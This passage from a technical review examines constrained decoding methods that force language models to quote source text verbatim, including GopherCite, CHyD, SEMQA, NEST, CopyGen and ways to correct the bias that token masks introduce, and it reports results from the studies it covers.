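Once the model has finished a claim, it has to name a page and quote something. A plain two-state switch doesn't require this, because it lets the model finish without ever opening a quotation.

With a few examples in the prompt, Gopher picked decent evidence but had trouble quoting it exactly, especially in long quotations. Menick and colleagues therefore used the mask while Gopher generated candidate answers, had people select the good ones, and fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of these. The fine-tuned model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time even without the mask.

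Their mask was an unfinished prototype, so they also discouraged bad quotations during the next stage of training, which rewarded answers that people were likely to prefer. An answer lost points if its quotation was inexact, empty or very short, or if it named a page that was not in the prompt.

Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The best version of GopherCite met both conditions on 80% of 115 factual questions, close to the 83.5% for reference answers with evidence selected by people. It met both on 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where it was least confident, its score rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

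These results depended on generating many answers and using a second model, trained on human preferences, to pick the best. On the factual questions, picking from 64 answers raised the share from 50% to 80%.

An exact quotation did little by itself. Without fine-tuning, Gopher wrote plausible and supported answers to only 20.7% of the forum questions when it chose its own quotations under the mask. When software instead picked the sentences that most resembled Gopher's answer, the share was 42.1%. Both methods took the evidence word for word from the page. (The second also chose among eight answers, so the comparison somewhat favors it.)

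### Constrained Hybrid Decoding

In September 2026, Signé, Moreno and colleagues presented a simpler version, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Several of them work at Airbus Protect, and they had in mind aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals exactly.

CHyD requires no training. The prompt asks the model to put evidence in square brackets and gives one or two examples. Generation then works as follows:

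1. The model writes without a mask until it produces the token "[".
2. The software finds the set F of tokens that would extend the quotation so far to a longer span of at least one passage. It looks them up in a suffix tree, which it builds from the tokens of the passages.
3. It masks every token except those in F and the closing bracket.
4. The model picks a token. If it picks "]", it returns to free text. Otherwise the software repeats steps 2 and 3.

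F may be empty when a quotation reaches the end of a passage. If it is, the software closes the bracket. The mask also blocks the end token during a quotation, so the model can't finish its answer with a bracket open. An answer can contain several quotations, each from a different passage. Some tokenizers combine a closing bracket with the punctuation after it, so CHyD also accepts "]." and "]," as closing markers.

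GopherCite combined free text with quotations that were forced to be verbatim during decoding in 2022, but Signé and colleagues omit it from their reference list and write that, among systems that mix free text and quotation, "no prior work explicitly enforces verbatim evidence extraction as a decoding constraint". Two systems from 2024 are also precedents. *From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024) names GopherCite as a forerunner of its own system, which alternates free text with exact quotations from a very large collection. *RetroLLM* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses special tokens to start and end a similar stage of enforced quotation. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies the switch to grammars. It let a model reason freely and enforced a grammar only between double angle brackets, which raised accuracy by up to 10 points.

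The CHyD study's more useful contribution is its measured comparison of enforced quotation with two alternatives, SEMQA and NEST, on the same models and questions.

### Quotation without enforcement: SEMQA and NEST

*SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) proposed answers that combine exact quotations with short stretches of free text. In an answer such as "The crossing opened in [1 1932]", the model writes everything, including the brackets, the source number and the quoted words, and nothing checks those words against the source.

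To train and test models on this task, they created QuoteSum, which contains 4,009 answers to 1,376 questions. People wrote the answers with a tool that copied selected text, so the quotations in the data set are real. Schuster and colleagues scored models by combining two measures:

SEMQA score = √(F1 of the quotations × ROUGE-L of the whole answer)

ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The largest fine-tuned model, a version of Flan-T5, scored 78.6. PaLM 2, prompted with only five examples, scored 66.2.

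People also rated answers from PaLM 2 in this format and in a format with ordinary citations. They found the answers with marked quotations more correct and slightly less fluent, and checked them in less than half the time per word. This is a good reason to mark quotations, but marking also makes invented quotations more dangerous, because a reader who trusts the brackets may not look for the words in the source.

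NEST copies text mainly to generate answers faster. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, start from a mixture like the one in CoCoLex. When the lookup in the source gives a confident match, NEST proposes several tokens of the source at once. It accepts each proposed token v with probability

min(1, P(v) / (γ · P_max)),

where P is the mixed distribution and P_max is the probability of its most likely token. The researchers set γ to 0.05, so NEST always accepts a token that is at least one-twentieth as probable as the favorite. If it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the proposal.

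NEST made Llama 2 70B 1.8 times as fast. In tests with several versions of Llama 2, between 33.2% and 95.5% of the tokens came from the source. But NEST copies any text to which the model assigns a high enough probability, whether or not that text is evidence. In one example from Signé and colleagues, the source gave the number of aircraft as 117, but NEST wrote "11" and copied only the second digit from the source.

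### How often the quotations were exact

Signé and colleagues tested all three methods with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 4B on four data sets:

| Data set | Questions | Average context (tokens) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,816 | 4.9 | put the right answer to a medical exam question into a sentence |
| MESAQA | 2,999 | 831.4 | explain a medical topic from clinical documents |
| QuoteSum | 451 | 138.9 | combine answers from several passages |
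| SEMAeroSQuAD | 1,420 | 166.3 | answer questions about aviation and space |

SEMAeroSQuAD was built from SQuAD questions by having Gemini 2.5 write a sentence around each original answer. One run had only the right passage in the prompt, and another added four distracting passages.

The contexts in MedMCQA are about as long as the answers, which average 5.1 tokens. These contexts are probably the exam's answer options, in which case the mask works much like a list of allowed values. Results on MedMCQA are therefore weak evidence about quoting from a real document.

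The table shows the percentage of bracketed quotations that appeared verbatim in the context, first for SEMQA and then for CHyD.

| Data set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 73.6 → 99.9 | 62.8 → 98.1 | 96.4 → 100.0 |
| MESAQA | 79.5 → 100.0 | 37.1 → 99.2 | 62.4 → 100.0 |
| QuoteSum | 86.7 → 100.0 | 79.3 → 98.4 | 93.9 → 99.8 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD, one passage | 96.2 → 100.0 | 76.3 → 98.3 | 95.8 → 100.0 |
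| SEMAeroSQuAD, five passages | 93.3 → 99.9 | 74.7 → 98.6 | 94.1 → 100.0 |

Without the mask, accuracy depended heavily on the model and the task. Qwen3 quoted accurately in four of the five settings but got more than a third of its quotations wrong on MESAQA, where the reference answers paraphrase long documents. The invented quotations could look convincing. One source described a test open to "anyone irrespective of experience", and Qwen3 quoted it as "anyone in the general public". With CHyD, at least 98.1% of quotations were exact in every setting.

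The text NEST copied was verbatim 72.1% to 99.8% of the time, but it was rarely the answer, with exact match never exceeding 17%.

### Whether the answers were better

The next table gives the percentage of exact matches between the quoted text and the reference answer, again for SEMQA and then CHyD.

| Data set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 33.4 → 37.9 | 30.9 → 41.5 | 53.3 → 51.4 |
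| MESAQA | 3.7 → 2.8 | 2.6 → 6.3 | 2.5 → 2.6 |
| QuoteSum | 25.5 → 25.7 | 26.2 → 29.1 | 35.8 → 36.2 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD, one passage | 17.7 → 19.4 | 36.9 → 36.8 | 39.7 → 40.0 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD, five passages | 14.8 → 15.8 | 29.9 → 26.0 | 38.1 → 38.0 |

The mask raised exact match in ten of the fifteen cases and lowered it in five, mostly by small amounts. The largest loss was 3.9 points, for Mistral with distracting passages. The only statistically significant gains over SEMQA were those of Llama and Mistral on MedMCQA, the least informative of the data sets. (The scores on MESAQA mean little, because its reference answers are whole sentences that a short quotation can't match.)

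Signé and colleagues conclude that the mask does not make extraction worse, but their F1 scores fell in eleven of the fifteen cases, including a drop from 51.6 to 39.0 for Mistral with distracting passages. Some loss is understandable, since a slightly misworded quotation still earns partial credit under SEMQA. When the mask blocks the model's most probable wording, the model has to copy something else or close the bracket.

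Tokenization may also contribute, because CHyD compares tokens rather than bytes and can therefore forbid the model's usual tokens for a correct quotation.

Some wrong answers were probably just too long. On SEMAeroSQuAD with one passage, Llama's output under CHyD contained the correct answer 86.5% of the time, but its quotations exactly matched that answer only 19.4% of the time.

The researchers also tested DistilBERT, a small encoder that predicts where an answer starts and ends. It scored 66.2% exact match on SEMAeroSQuAD with one passage, far above CHyD's best result of 40.0%, and 55.9% on QuoteSum. It had an advantage on the aviation questions because its training data came from SQuAD and may have included some of them. On MedMCQA, which requires medical knowledge, it scored only 2.2%. Its answers were verbatim 98.8% to 99.9% of the time, with the exceptions arising because the software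 rebuilt the text from tokens and sometimes changed the spacing or punctuation.

### Fluency, speed and declining to answer

The mask had little effect on the wording of the answers as a whole, as measured by ROUGE-L, which scores similarity to a reference answer. Averaged over the four data sets, with one passage for SEMAeroSQuAD, the score went from 44.7 to 44.5 for Llama, from 43.5 to 44.4 for Mistral and from 47.2 to 46.1 for Qwen3. Mistral's gain came entirely from MedMCQA, and its scores on the other three data sets fell by 1.0 to 3.4 points. Nobody rated how well the answers read, and Signé and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings would help.

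CHyD was much slower on long contexts. On MESAQA, it took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for SEMQA and 2.4 to 3.7 for NEST. Signé and colleagues attribute the delay to the quotation phases and say that it grows with the number of quotations. But context length seems to matter more. For the same questions on SEMAeroSQuAD, the mask added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds with one passage and about 3.5 seconds with five.

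Most of this delay is probably avoidable. Engines such as llguidance and XGrammar compute a mask in well under a millisecond, so the delay likely comes from how CHyD builds or searches its suffix tree.

A model under CHyD can use free text, where no mask applies, to decline to answer. The prompt told the models to write "No answer" if the context did not contain an answer, which was true of 24.6% of the questions in SEMAeroSQuAD. The table shows how often the models were right about whether a question had an answer, first for SEMQA and then for CHyD.

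| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87.8% → 86.7% | 84.9% → 82.4% | 88.0% → 87.6% |
| Five | 83.2% → 83.2% | 81.1% → 80.1% | 86.2% → 86.1% |

The mask made little difference, but these figures overstate how well both methods perform, because a model that always answered would score 75.4%. Judging by the published precision and recall, with one passage Mistral declined only about 30% of the unanswerable questions under CHyD and 41% under SEMQA. Llama and Qwen3 declined a little over half under either method. When a model answered an unanswerable question, CHyD could still supply an exact quotation from a passage that did not contain the answer.

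### When the opening marker fails

Signé and colleagues trace the remaining inexact quotations to the opening bracket. CHyD turns on its mask when the model produces the token "[", but a tokenizer may also have tokens that join a bracket to the next letter, such as "[S". If the model produces one of these, the mask stays off and the model writes the quotation freely, as it would under SEMQA. The reader can't tell from the brackets that the quotation was not enforced.

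Software could prevent this by masking tokens that join the bracket to the first letter of the quotation in free text, so the model has to write the bracket alone. It could also track the output as bytes and allow "[S" only if a span of the source starts with "S". Even without either fix, a string search of the finished answer would find any quotation that is not in the source.

A missing marker is harder to detect. If the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" without brackets, the mask never turns on. The verbatim scores don't drop either, because they count only bracketed text. Signé and colleagues describe skipped markers as rare, and suggest fine-tuning models to switch modes and giving them dedicated marker tokens. GopherCite's rules, which require a quotation after every marked claim, are another partial remedy.

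Using ordinary brackets as quotation markers can also end a quotation early. If a source contains a reference number such as "[3]", copying its closing bracket would close the quotation, and the mask would not cover what follows. GopherCite's two-character markers are much less likely to occur in a source, and its training penalized quotations that contained them.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (October 2026) describes a method for a related task that had far fewer failures. The model marks and labels spans in place instead of quoting them within an answer. Of 255,312 outputs, 0.022% (about 56) violated the guarantee that every span was verbatim and had a permitted label. The other errors were in which spans the model chose.

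## Why a mask can lead to the wrong span

Some of these wrong choices come from the mask itself. A span constraint checks only whether the next token continues a stretch of the source, not how likely the model is to keep following the source from there. The model can therefore begin with a probable word and then have to continue with very improbable ones.

Suppose a model is asked when the bridge opened. Its first token is "In" with probability 0.6, "1932" with probability 0.3, and a word outside the passage with probability 0.1. After "In", the model nearly always continues with "1932" and gives "May" a probability of 0.01. But "May" is the only word that follows a capitalized "In" in the passage.

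For simplicity, assume the model never stops right after "In", always completes "In May" with "1931" and then stops, and always stops after "1932". At the first step, the mask removes the words outside the passage, which raises the probability of "In" to 0.67 and that of "1932" to 0.33. After "In", the mask allows only "May", whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The model therefore answers "In May 1931" two-thirds of the time.

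Suppose the model answers 1,000 times without a mask, and software keeps only the answers that are spans. It would keep about 300 copies of "1932" and 6 of "In May 1931", so the wrong date would make up only 2% of the valid answers.

| Output | No mask | Mask | Valid outputs of the unmasked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In May 1931 | 0.6% | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| 1932 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 98.0% |
| Anything else | 69.4% | 0% | 0% |

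### Masking and conditioning

The last column shows the result of conditioning, which means restricting the model's distribution over complete outputs to the valid ones. A mask instead restricts the distribution over the next token, one step at a time. Let s be the output so far and p(v | s) the probability that the model gives to v as the next token. The mask uses

q(v | s) = p(v | s) / Σ p(w | s),

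where v is an allowed token and the sum runs over all allowed tokens w. Conditioning uses

p\*(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / Σ p(w | s) · h(sw).

The extra factor h(sv) is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued after s and v without a mask. In the example, h is 0.01 for "In" and 1 for "1932". The weights are therefore 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which normalize to the 2% and 98% in the table.

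Alpay and Senturk prove that the two formulas agree at a given step only if h is the same for every allowed token. They also prove a limit on how far apart the formulas can be, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. At any one step, the divergence is at most the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest h to the smallest. Here that ratio is 100, so the limit is 4.6, and the actual divergence is 2.0.

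With a span constraint, this condition probably fails most often at the first word. Words such as "The" and "In" begin many paraphrases, and they also occur in almost any document, so the mask allows them. A number or a rare name is more likely to lead to a real copy. The method in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* may have this problem less often, because it prompts the model to reproduce the whole passage with tags added, so the next word of the passage is usually both allowed and probable.

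*Constrained Decoding* proves that a mask cannot make a valid correct answer less probable. The example is consistent with this, since the mask raised the probability of "1932" from 30% to 33%, but it raised the probability of the wrong span far more. At each step, the mask divides an answer's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the feasible mass. The overall divisor is 0.9 for "1932" but 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "In May 1931", so the mask makes "In May 1931" 111 times as probable.

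The proof also concerns sampling. With greedy decoding, the unmasked model gives the correct answer, "In 1932", but this is not a span of the supplied text. The masked model copies the span "In May 1931", which is incorrect.

The same bias appears in much simpler settings. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2024 example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. They are all equally probable without a mask, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With a mask, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and after that only 00000 is possible. That string gets a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 get 1/32 each.

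*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an even smaller example: strings of three binary digits with exactly one 1. With the mask, 100 has a probability of 1/2, while 010 and 001 have 1/4 each. A first digit of 1 leaves one valid string and a first digit of 0 leaves two, but the mask doesn't adjust the first digit's probabilities for this difference.

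### Correcting the choice during generation

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without a mask and software discards invalid outputs. This gives exactly the conditioned distribution. In the bridge example it takes 3.3 attempts on average, but a model that writes a span only once in a thousand answers would need about a thousand. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) attributes the adoption of masks to this inefficiency. It also describes ASAp, a 2024 method that uses each sample to identify beginnings that lead to invalid outputs and makes them less probable in later samples.

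*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the current output by letting the software go back and change earlier tokens. Its main example is a program that needs the rank of a matrix. The installed version of PyTorch has replaced the function `matrix_rank` with `linalg.matrix_rank`. Without a mask, the model gave the old name a probability of 57.44%, the new one 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, only 0.20%.

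A mask that allowed only existing functions raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%. The model often began with "matrix", which the mask allowed because `matrix_power` exists. After "matrix_", the model gave 99.59% of its probability to "rank", which the mask removed.

AdapTrack starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a valid output, and revises this as it finds tokens that the rule forbids. In the bridge example, it would work like this:

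1. The model picks "In", which has a masked probability of 0.667.
2. The software finds that the allowed tokens after "In" hold only 1% of the probability.
3. It lowers its estimate of h for "In" from 1 to 0.01, which lowers the probability of "In" to 0.020.
4. It keeps "In" with a probability of 0.020 / 0.667, or about 3%. Otherwise it goes back and writes "1932".

The final answer is "In May 1931" 2% of the time, as it should be. With a more complicated rule, the correction would cover only the forbidden tokens the software had already found.

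Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions from TensorFlow, another programming library. The functions' names have an extra prefix in the newer version. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote the correct new name 6% of the time without a mask, 11% with an ordinary mask and 51% with AdapTrack. This test was designed to provoke the problem. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, AdapTrack beat the ordinary mask by 11 to 14 points with each of four models. On general programming problems, the gains were 0.6 to 5 points.

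AdapTrack ran the model more often than the ordinary mask did, by about 20% with the old TensorFlow names and about 60% with the new ones. Tests that let the software go back at most eight tokens kept nearly all the benefit.

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weighting for outputs that must come from a fixed list. Its method, DISC, generates an answer under a mask, then accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the feasible mass at each step. In the bridge example, DISC would accept "1932" 90% of the time and "In May 1931" 0.9% of the time. Multiplying these rates by how often the model produces each answer under the mask gives 0.3 and 0.006, the answers' probabilities without a mask.

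Accepting an answer this way takes as many attempts on average as rejection sampling, 3.3 in this case. But if DISC rejects K answers, a preset limit, it generates K more and picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to its product. It therefore always returns an answer from the list, and the bias shrinks as K grows.

Ye and colleagues tested DISC on lists of millions of Wikipedia titles. When models had to identify which page a name referred to, one model's average F1 rose from 76.8 with an ordinary mask to 80.0 with K = 4, and another's rose from 77.6 to 78.9. In a search task with Llama 3.2 3B, the relevance score rose from 0.640 with K = 1 to 0.735 with K = 4, but the run took nearly four times as long.

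### Learning the correction in advance

Other methods do most of their computation before anyone asks a question. Özgü and colleagues train a small model, SHIM, to estimate h. They sample 1,000 outputs from the language model without a mask and record whether each is valid. SHIM learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser state, which a grammar engine already tracks. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of SHIM's estimate to the logit of each allowed token. The mask stays in place, so a bad estimate can't produce an invalid output.

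In tests with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers, the simpler of SHIM's two full versions reduced the average KL divergence from the conditioned distribution from 0.165 to 0.038. It did better than the ordinary mask on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for the mask and 16.6 for ASAp. On four database queries, it improved three and made one worse. These results measure how well SHIM preserves the model's own probabilities, not whether the outputs were correct.

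*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model instead. During training, the model writes several outputs under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each one in two ways. The first score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The second is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, which penalizes vague answers. Training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. The frozen copy scores the outputs without the mask, so an improbable step such as "May" after "In" still lowers the output's score.

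Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, GrammarRL raised the average score by 9.8 points over the untrained model with the same mask and greedy decoding. It improved results for all nine combinations of task and model size and did not slow generation. Using each score alone was less reliable. With only the second, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 for recognizing names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

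Beam search is a simpler alternative. On the name task, it beat GrammarRL with greedy decoding at all three sizes. But beam search corrects the bias in the bridge example only if it ranks the candidates by their original probabilities, 0.3 and 0.006. If it uses the masked probabilities, "In May 1931" still ranks first.

None of these four studies tested copying spans from a supplied passage. AdapTrack was tested on code and formal languages, DISC on lists of titles, and SHIM on formal expressions and database queries. GrammarRL was tested on translation into written signs, classification, and picking names from a fixed vocabulary.

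AdapTrack and DISC could probably work with a span constraint as they are, because they need only the mask and the model's probabilities. SHIM needs training for each grammar, and a span constraint changes with every document. GrammarRL has the same problem unless training on some documents carries over to others.

GrammarRL's scores might also favor long quotations. In the bridge example, the average log-probability per token is −1.20 for "1932" and −1.71 for "In May 1931", so the first score favors the right answer. But if the model were certain of every word after "May", the whole second sentence would average −0.64 and beat "1932", because those words would raise its average despite the one improbable step.

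### Scoring every span

All four corrections avoid calculating the probability of every valid output. That calculation would be impossible for a format such as JSON, which allows infinitely many outputs, and Ye and colleagues call it impractical for large lists. A passage, however, has few enough spans to score them all, as researchers did with older models that pointed to answers in the text. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) gave each candidate span its own score and applied one softmax to all of them, which was more accurate than predicting the start and end independently.

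Castel and colleagues did the same with a model that writes, in the 2022 study that measured how often T5's answers occurred in the passage. Their algorithm, exact-extract, computes the probability that the model would write each span and then stop, and returns the most probable one. With xᵢ … xⱼ for the tokens of a span, the score is

score(i, j) = log P(xᵢ) + log P(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ) + … + log P(xⱼ | xᵢ … xⱼ₋₁) + log P(end | xᵢ … xⱼ),

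where every probability also depends on the passage and the question.

In the bridge example, "1932" has a probability of 0.3 and "In May 1931" has 0.006, so exact-extract returns "1932". Conditioning would divide both probabilities by their total, 0.306, and leave their order unchanged. Software could also pick a span at random in proportion to these probabilities, which would sample from exactly the conditioned distribution that AdapTrack, DISC and SHIM approximate.

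Many spans begin the same way, so running the model separately on each one would repeat work. "May", "May 1931" and "May 1931 its" all begin the suffix that runs from "May" to the end of the passage. Running the model once on this suffix gives the probability of each next token and of stopping at each point, which is enough to score every span that starts with "May". The bridge passage therefore needs 14 runs, one for each suffix, instead of 105.

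Castel and colleagues compared exact-extract with ordinary greedy decoding on eight question-answering data sets. The table gives F1 for greedy decoding, then exact-extract, by number of training examples.

| Data set | No examples | 16 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 50.4 → 60.0 | 81.3 → 82.6 | 91.2 → 91.2 |
| TriviaQA | 61.7 → 67.9 | 70.6 → 74.8 | 79.9 → 80.5 |
| Natural Questions | 42.1 → 55.4 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 72.4 → 73.6 |
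| NewsQA | 19.2 → 36.3 | 41.7 → 44.7 | 61.4 → 62.3 |
| SearchQA | 24.0 → 34.7 | 61.9 → 64.1 | 83.0 → 82.9 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 → 51.3 | 66.3 → 65.9 | 78.7 → 78.3 |
| BioASQ | 55.5 → 62.8 | 74.7 → 73.8 | 94.2 → 93.3 |
| TextbookQA | 17.8 → 36.0 | 41.6 → 49.9 | 73.5 → 73.4 |

Without training examples, exact-extract was better on every data set, by 11.3 points on average. The advantage fell to 2.8 points with 16 examples and to 0.3 with 1,024.

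Greedy decoding did slightly better than exact-extract on HotpotQA and BioASQ once the model had some training, and Castel and colleagues trace this to tokenization. When a passage contains "(1971)", for example, T5's tokenizer joins the opening bracket to "19", so no sequence of the passage's tokens spells "1971" alone. Exact-extract therefore can't return "1971" as an answer, although greedy decoding can.

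The greedy runs had no mask, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm masking does. The gains combine the benefit of staying inside the passage with the benefit of choosing the best span there. But a mask that compares characters would have left unchanged any greedy answer that was already a span, because each token was the model's first choice. With greedy decoding, the bias can therefore affect only the other answers, which on SQuAD made up two-thirds of the total without training and 0.5% after full training.

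The bias is therefore probably small for a model that already copies well and larger for one that tends to paraphrase. Training can also help as much as a better search. Castel and colleagues trained T5 further to fill in phrases that appeared elsewhere in the same passage. After this training, and without any question-answering examples, greedy decoding beat exact-extract on four of the eight data sets, including SQuAD (71.4 to 69.4).

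### Using exact-extract with a decoder-only model

T5 has a separate encoder that reads the passage, but exact-extract needs only next-token probabilities, which a decoder-only model also provides. Software can process the passage and question once, store the result, and then run each suffix of the passage through the model as a possible answer. The gains are less certain to carry over, because the T5 model had 800 million parameters and no training on labeled tasks, while current models are much better at following instructions to quote.

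The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the passage. The suffixes of a 1,000-token passage add up to about 500,000 tokens, or about 30,000 if answers are limited to 30 tokens. A developer could also skip most of the spans without changing the result, because adding a token never makes a span more probable. Once the software has scored "1932" at 0.3, it can drop any other beginning with a lower probability. Only "In" remains, and it drops out at the next token, when the span's probability falls to 0.006.

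This search needs the model's probabilities for text the software supplies. Developers can get these from a model they run themselves, but commercial services may not provide them. If the quotation is part of a longer answer, the software can score the closing quotation marker instead of the end token.

Even an exact search returns only the span to which the model assigns the highest probability. If nearly all of the model's probability is on paraphrases, the search ranks spans by very small probabilities, which may be a poor guide to the right answer. The search can also favor a span that ends too early, because each added word lowers the span's total probability.

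## Deciding where a copied span starts and stops

A span constraint allows the end token after every word of a quotation, so it can't determine where the quotation should end. If a user asks for the sentence about the bridge's opening, the constraint allows both "The bridge opened" and "The bridge opened in 1932. In May", although neither is the sentence the user asked for.

Models often choose the wrong boundaries for a span even when a mask prevents every copying error. With the method in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, 12.8% of the spans that models marked in a standard collection of news sentences had the right label but the wrong boundaries. When models listed each span with surrounding text, the figure was 3.7%. On legal questions, the marked spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 in the reference answers. *ConstructCIE* (2026), which tested extracting causes from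 construction accident reports, also found boundary errors. Invented text accounted for 87.4% of Llama 3.2 3B's errors with one extraction method and 28.8% with another. Spans that were too long or too short made up a larger share of the errors with the second method.

### A benchmark for copying a requested passage

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how often models return exactly the passage a user asked for. Their October study also introduced CopyGen, an add-on that helps a model keep to the source and stop in the right place. The benchmark has four tasks:

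| Task | Test questions | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 141 | named clauses from a company's legal filings, in a JSON object |
| Articles | 145 | a passage from a biomedical paper |
| Code | 229 | a short explanation of a block of Python, then the block itself |
| Random keys | 250 | the whole of a made-up encryption key |

For the first three tasks, the prompt identifies the start of the passage by a clause heading, its opening words or its first line of code, so the model mainly has to find the end. For the keys, it has to copy everything.

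An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from blank lines and leading or trailing spaces. For code, the scoring also ignores indentation differences that apply to the whole block. This standard is strict because real documents contain stray text. In the study's sample contract, the string "201380721_5" interrupts a sentence, and the reference answer includes it. A model that tends to "fix" text, as Semin and colleagues describe, would probably leave it out.

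The reference answers may be flawed too. In the sample article question, the source includes a citation number, "[33]", that the reference answer omits, so an exact copy would be marked wrong. If other questions have the same flaw, even a model that copied perfectly would score below 100%.

Zhang and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Sometimes a model changed a token in the middle of the passage, and sometimes it copied past the end. They compared the logit of the next source token, x, with that of its strongest rival:

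Δ = ℓ(x) − max ℓ(v), where the maximum runs over every other token v.

The source margin, Δ, was usually large for correctly copied tokens. Where a model changed a token, the margin was typically just below zero, meaning the correct token scored slightly lower than the one chosen. Where a model copied past the end of the span, the margin was typically just above zero, meaning the source's next token scored slightly higher than the alternatives. A fixed adjustment can't correct both errors, because preventing changed tokens requires raising the margin and preventing overruns requires lowering it.

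### How CopyGen works

CopyGen leaves the language model unchanged and adds three small trained networks. At each step, the software works as follows:

1. It finds the longest ending of the output that also occurs in the source. If this match is shorter than five tokens, the model writes its next token as usual.
2. The first network, the trigger, predicts from the model's internal vector and the length of the match whether to copy.
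3. If so, the second network proposes how many tokens to copy from the point where the match ends.
4. The software runs the model over the proposed tokens and calculates the margin of each. The third network adds a correction of between −8 and 8.
5. The software accepts tokens until it reaches one whose corrected margin is not above zero. It writes the accepted tokens all at once.

If the match occurs in several places, the software tries several continuations and keeps the one with the most accepted tokens. If it accepts no tokens, it adds the correction to the logits of the possible next source tokens, and the model then picks the next token from its whole vocabulary.

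Suppose that a user asks for the first sentence of the bridge passage, and the model has written "The bridge opened in 1932". These five tokens match the source, and the software proposes the next three: a full stop, "In" and "May". With invented logits, the check might go like this:

| Proposed token | Strongest rival | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | comma | 6.0 − 6.4 = −0.4 | +1.5 | 1.1 | accepted |
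| In | end token | 5.2 − 4.9 = 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 | rejected |
| May | | | | | dropped |

With the correction, the software writes the full stop instead of a comma and drops the rest of the proposal. At the next step, it proposes "In" again and rejects it again. The correction then lowers the logit of "In" from 5.2 to 4.2, below the end token's 4.9, so the answer ends where it should. But if the trigger had predicted ordinary writing at that step, the model would have written "In" and continued past the correct end.

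The study traces two real corrections, each of which preserved a source token that a model would otherwise have missed. In a random key, a model was about to write "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". In an article, a model was about to stop after the first sentence of a procedure, although the requested passage continued.

The third network learns from passages whose ends are known. Training pushes the corrected margin above 1 for tokens inside the passage and below −1 for tokens past its end. Most tokens inside a passage are easy, so each one is weighted by its difficulty:

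w = σ(−yΔ), where y is 1 inside the passage and −1 past its end.

A mid-passage token with a margin of 10 gets a weight of about 0.00005, while the full stop in the example gets 0.6. When the researchers weighted all tokens equally, average exact match fell by 10 to 16 points, depending on the model.

### What CopyGen improved

Zhang and colleagues tested CopyGen on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, with and without fine-tuning on the same tasks. The table gives exact match, averaged over the three models.

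| Task | Original model | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

CopyGen raised the average by 18 points without changing the models, but fine-tuning raised it by 39. The difference was largest on contracts, where fine-tuning on 658 examples raised exact match from 13.7% to 95.0%. The original models' low scores there probably reflect errors in the format and extent of the answer more than an inability to copy.

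With fine-tuned models, CopyGen's gains came almost entirely from the random-key task, and mostly from one model, Qwen3-4B, which rose from 56.0% to 90.4%. On the other three tasks combined, CopyGen added 7 correct answers out of 1,545.

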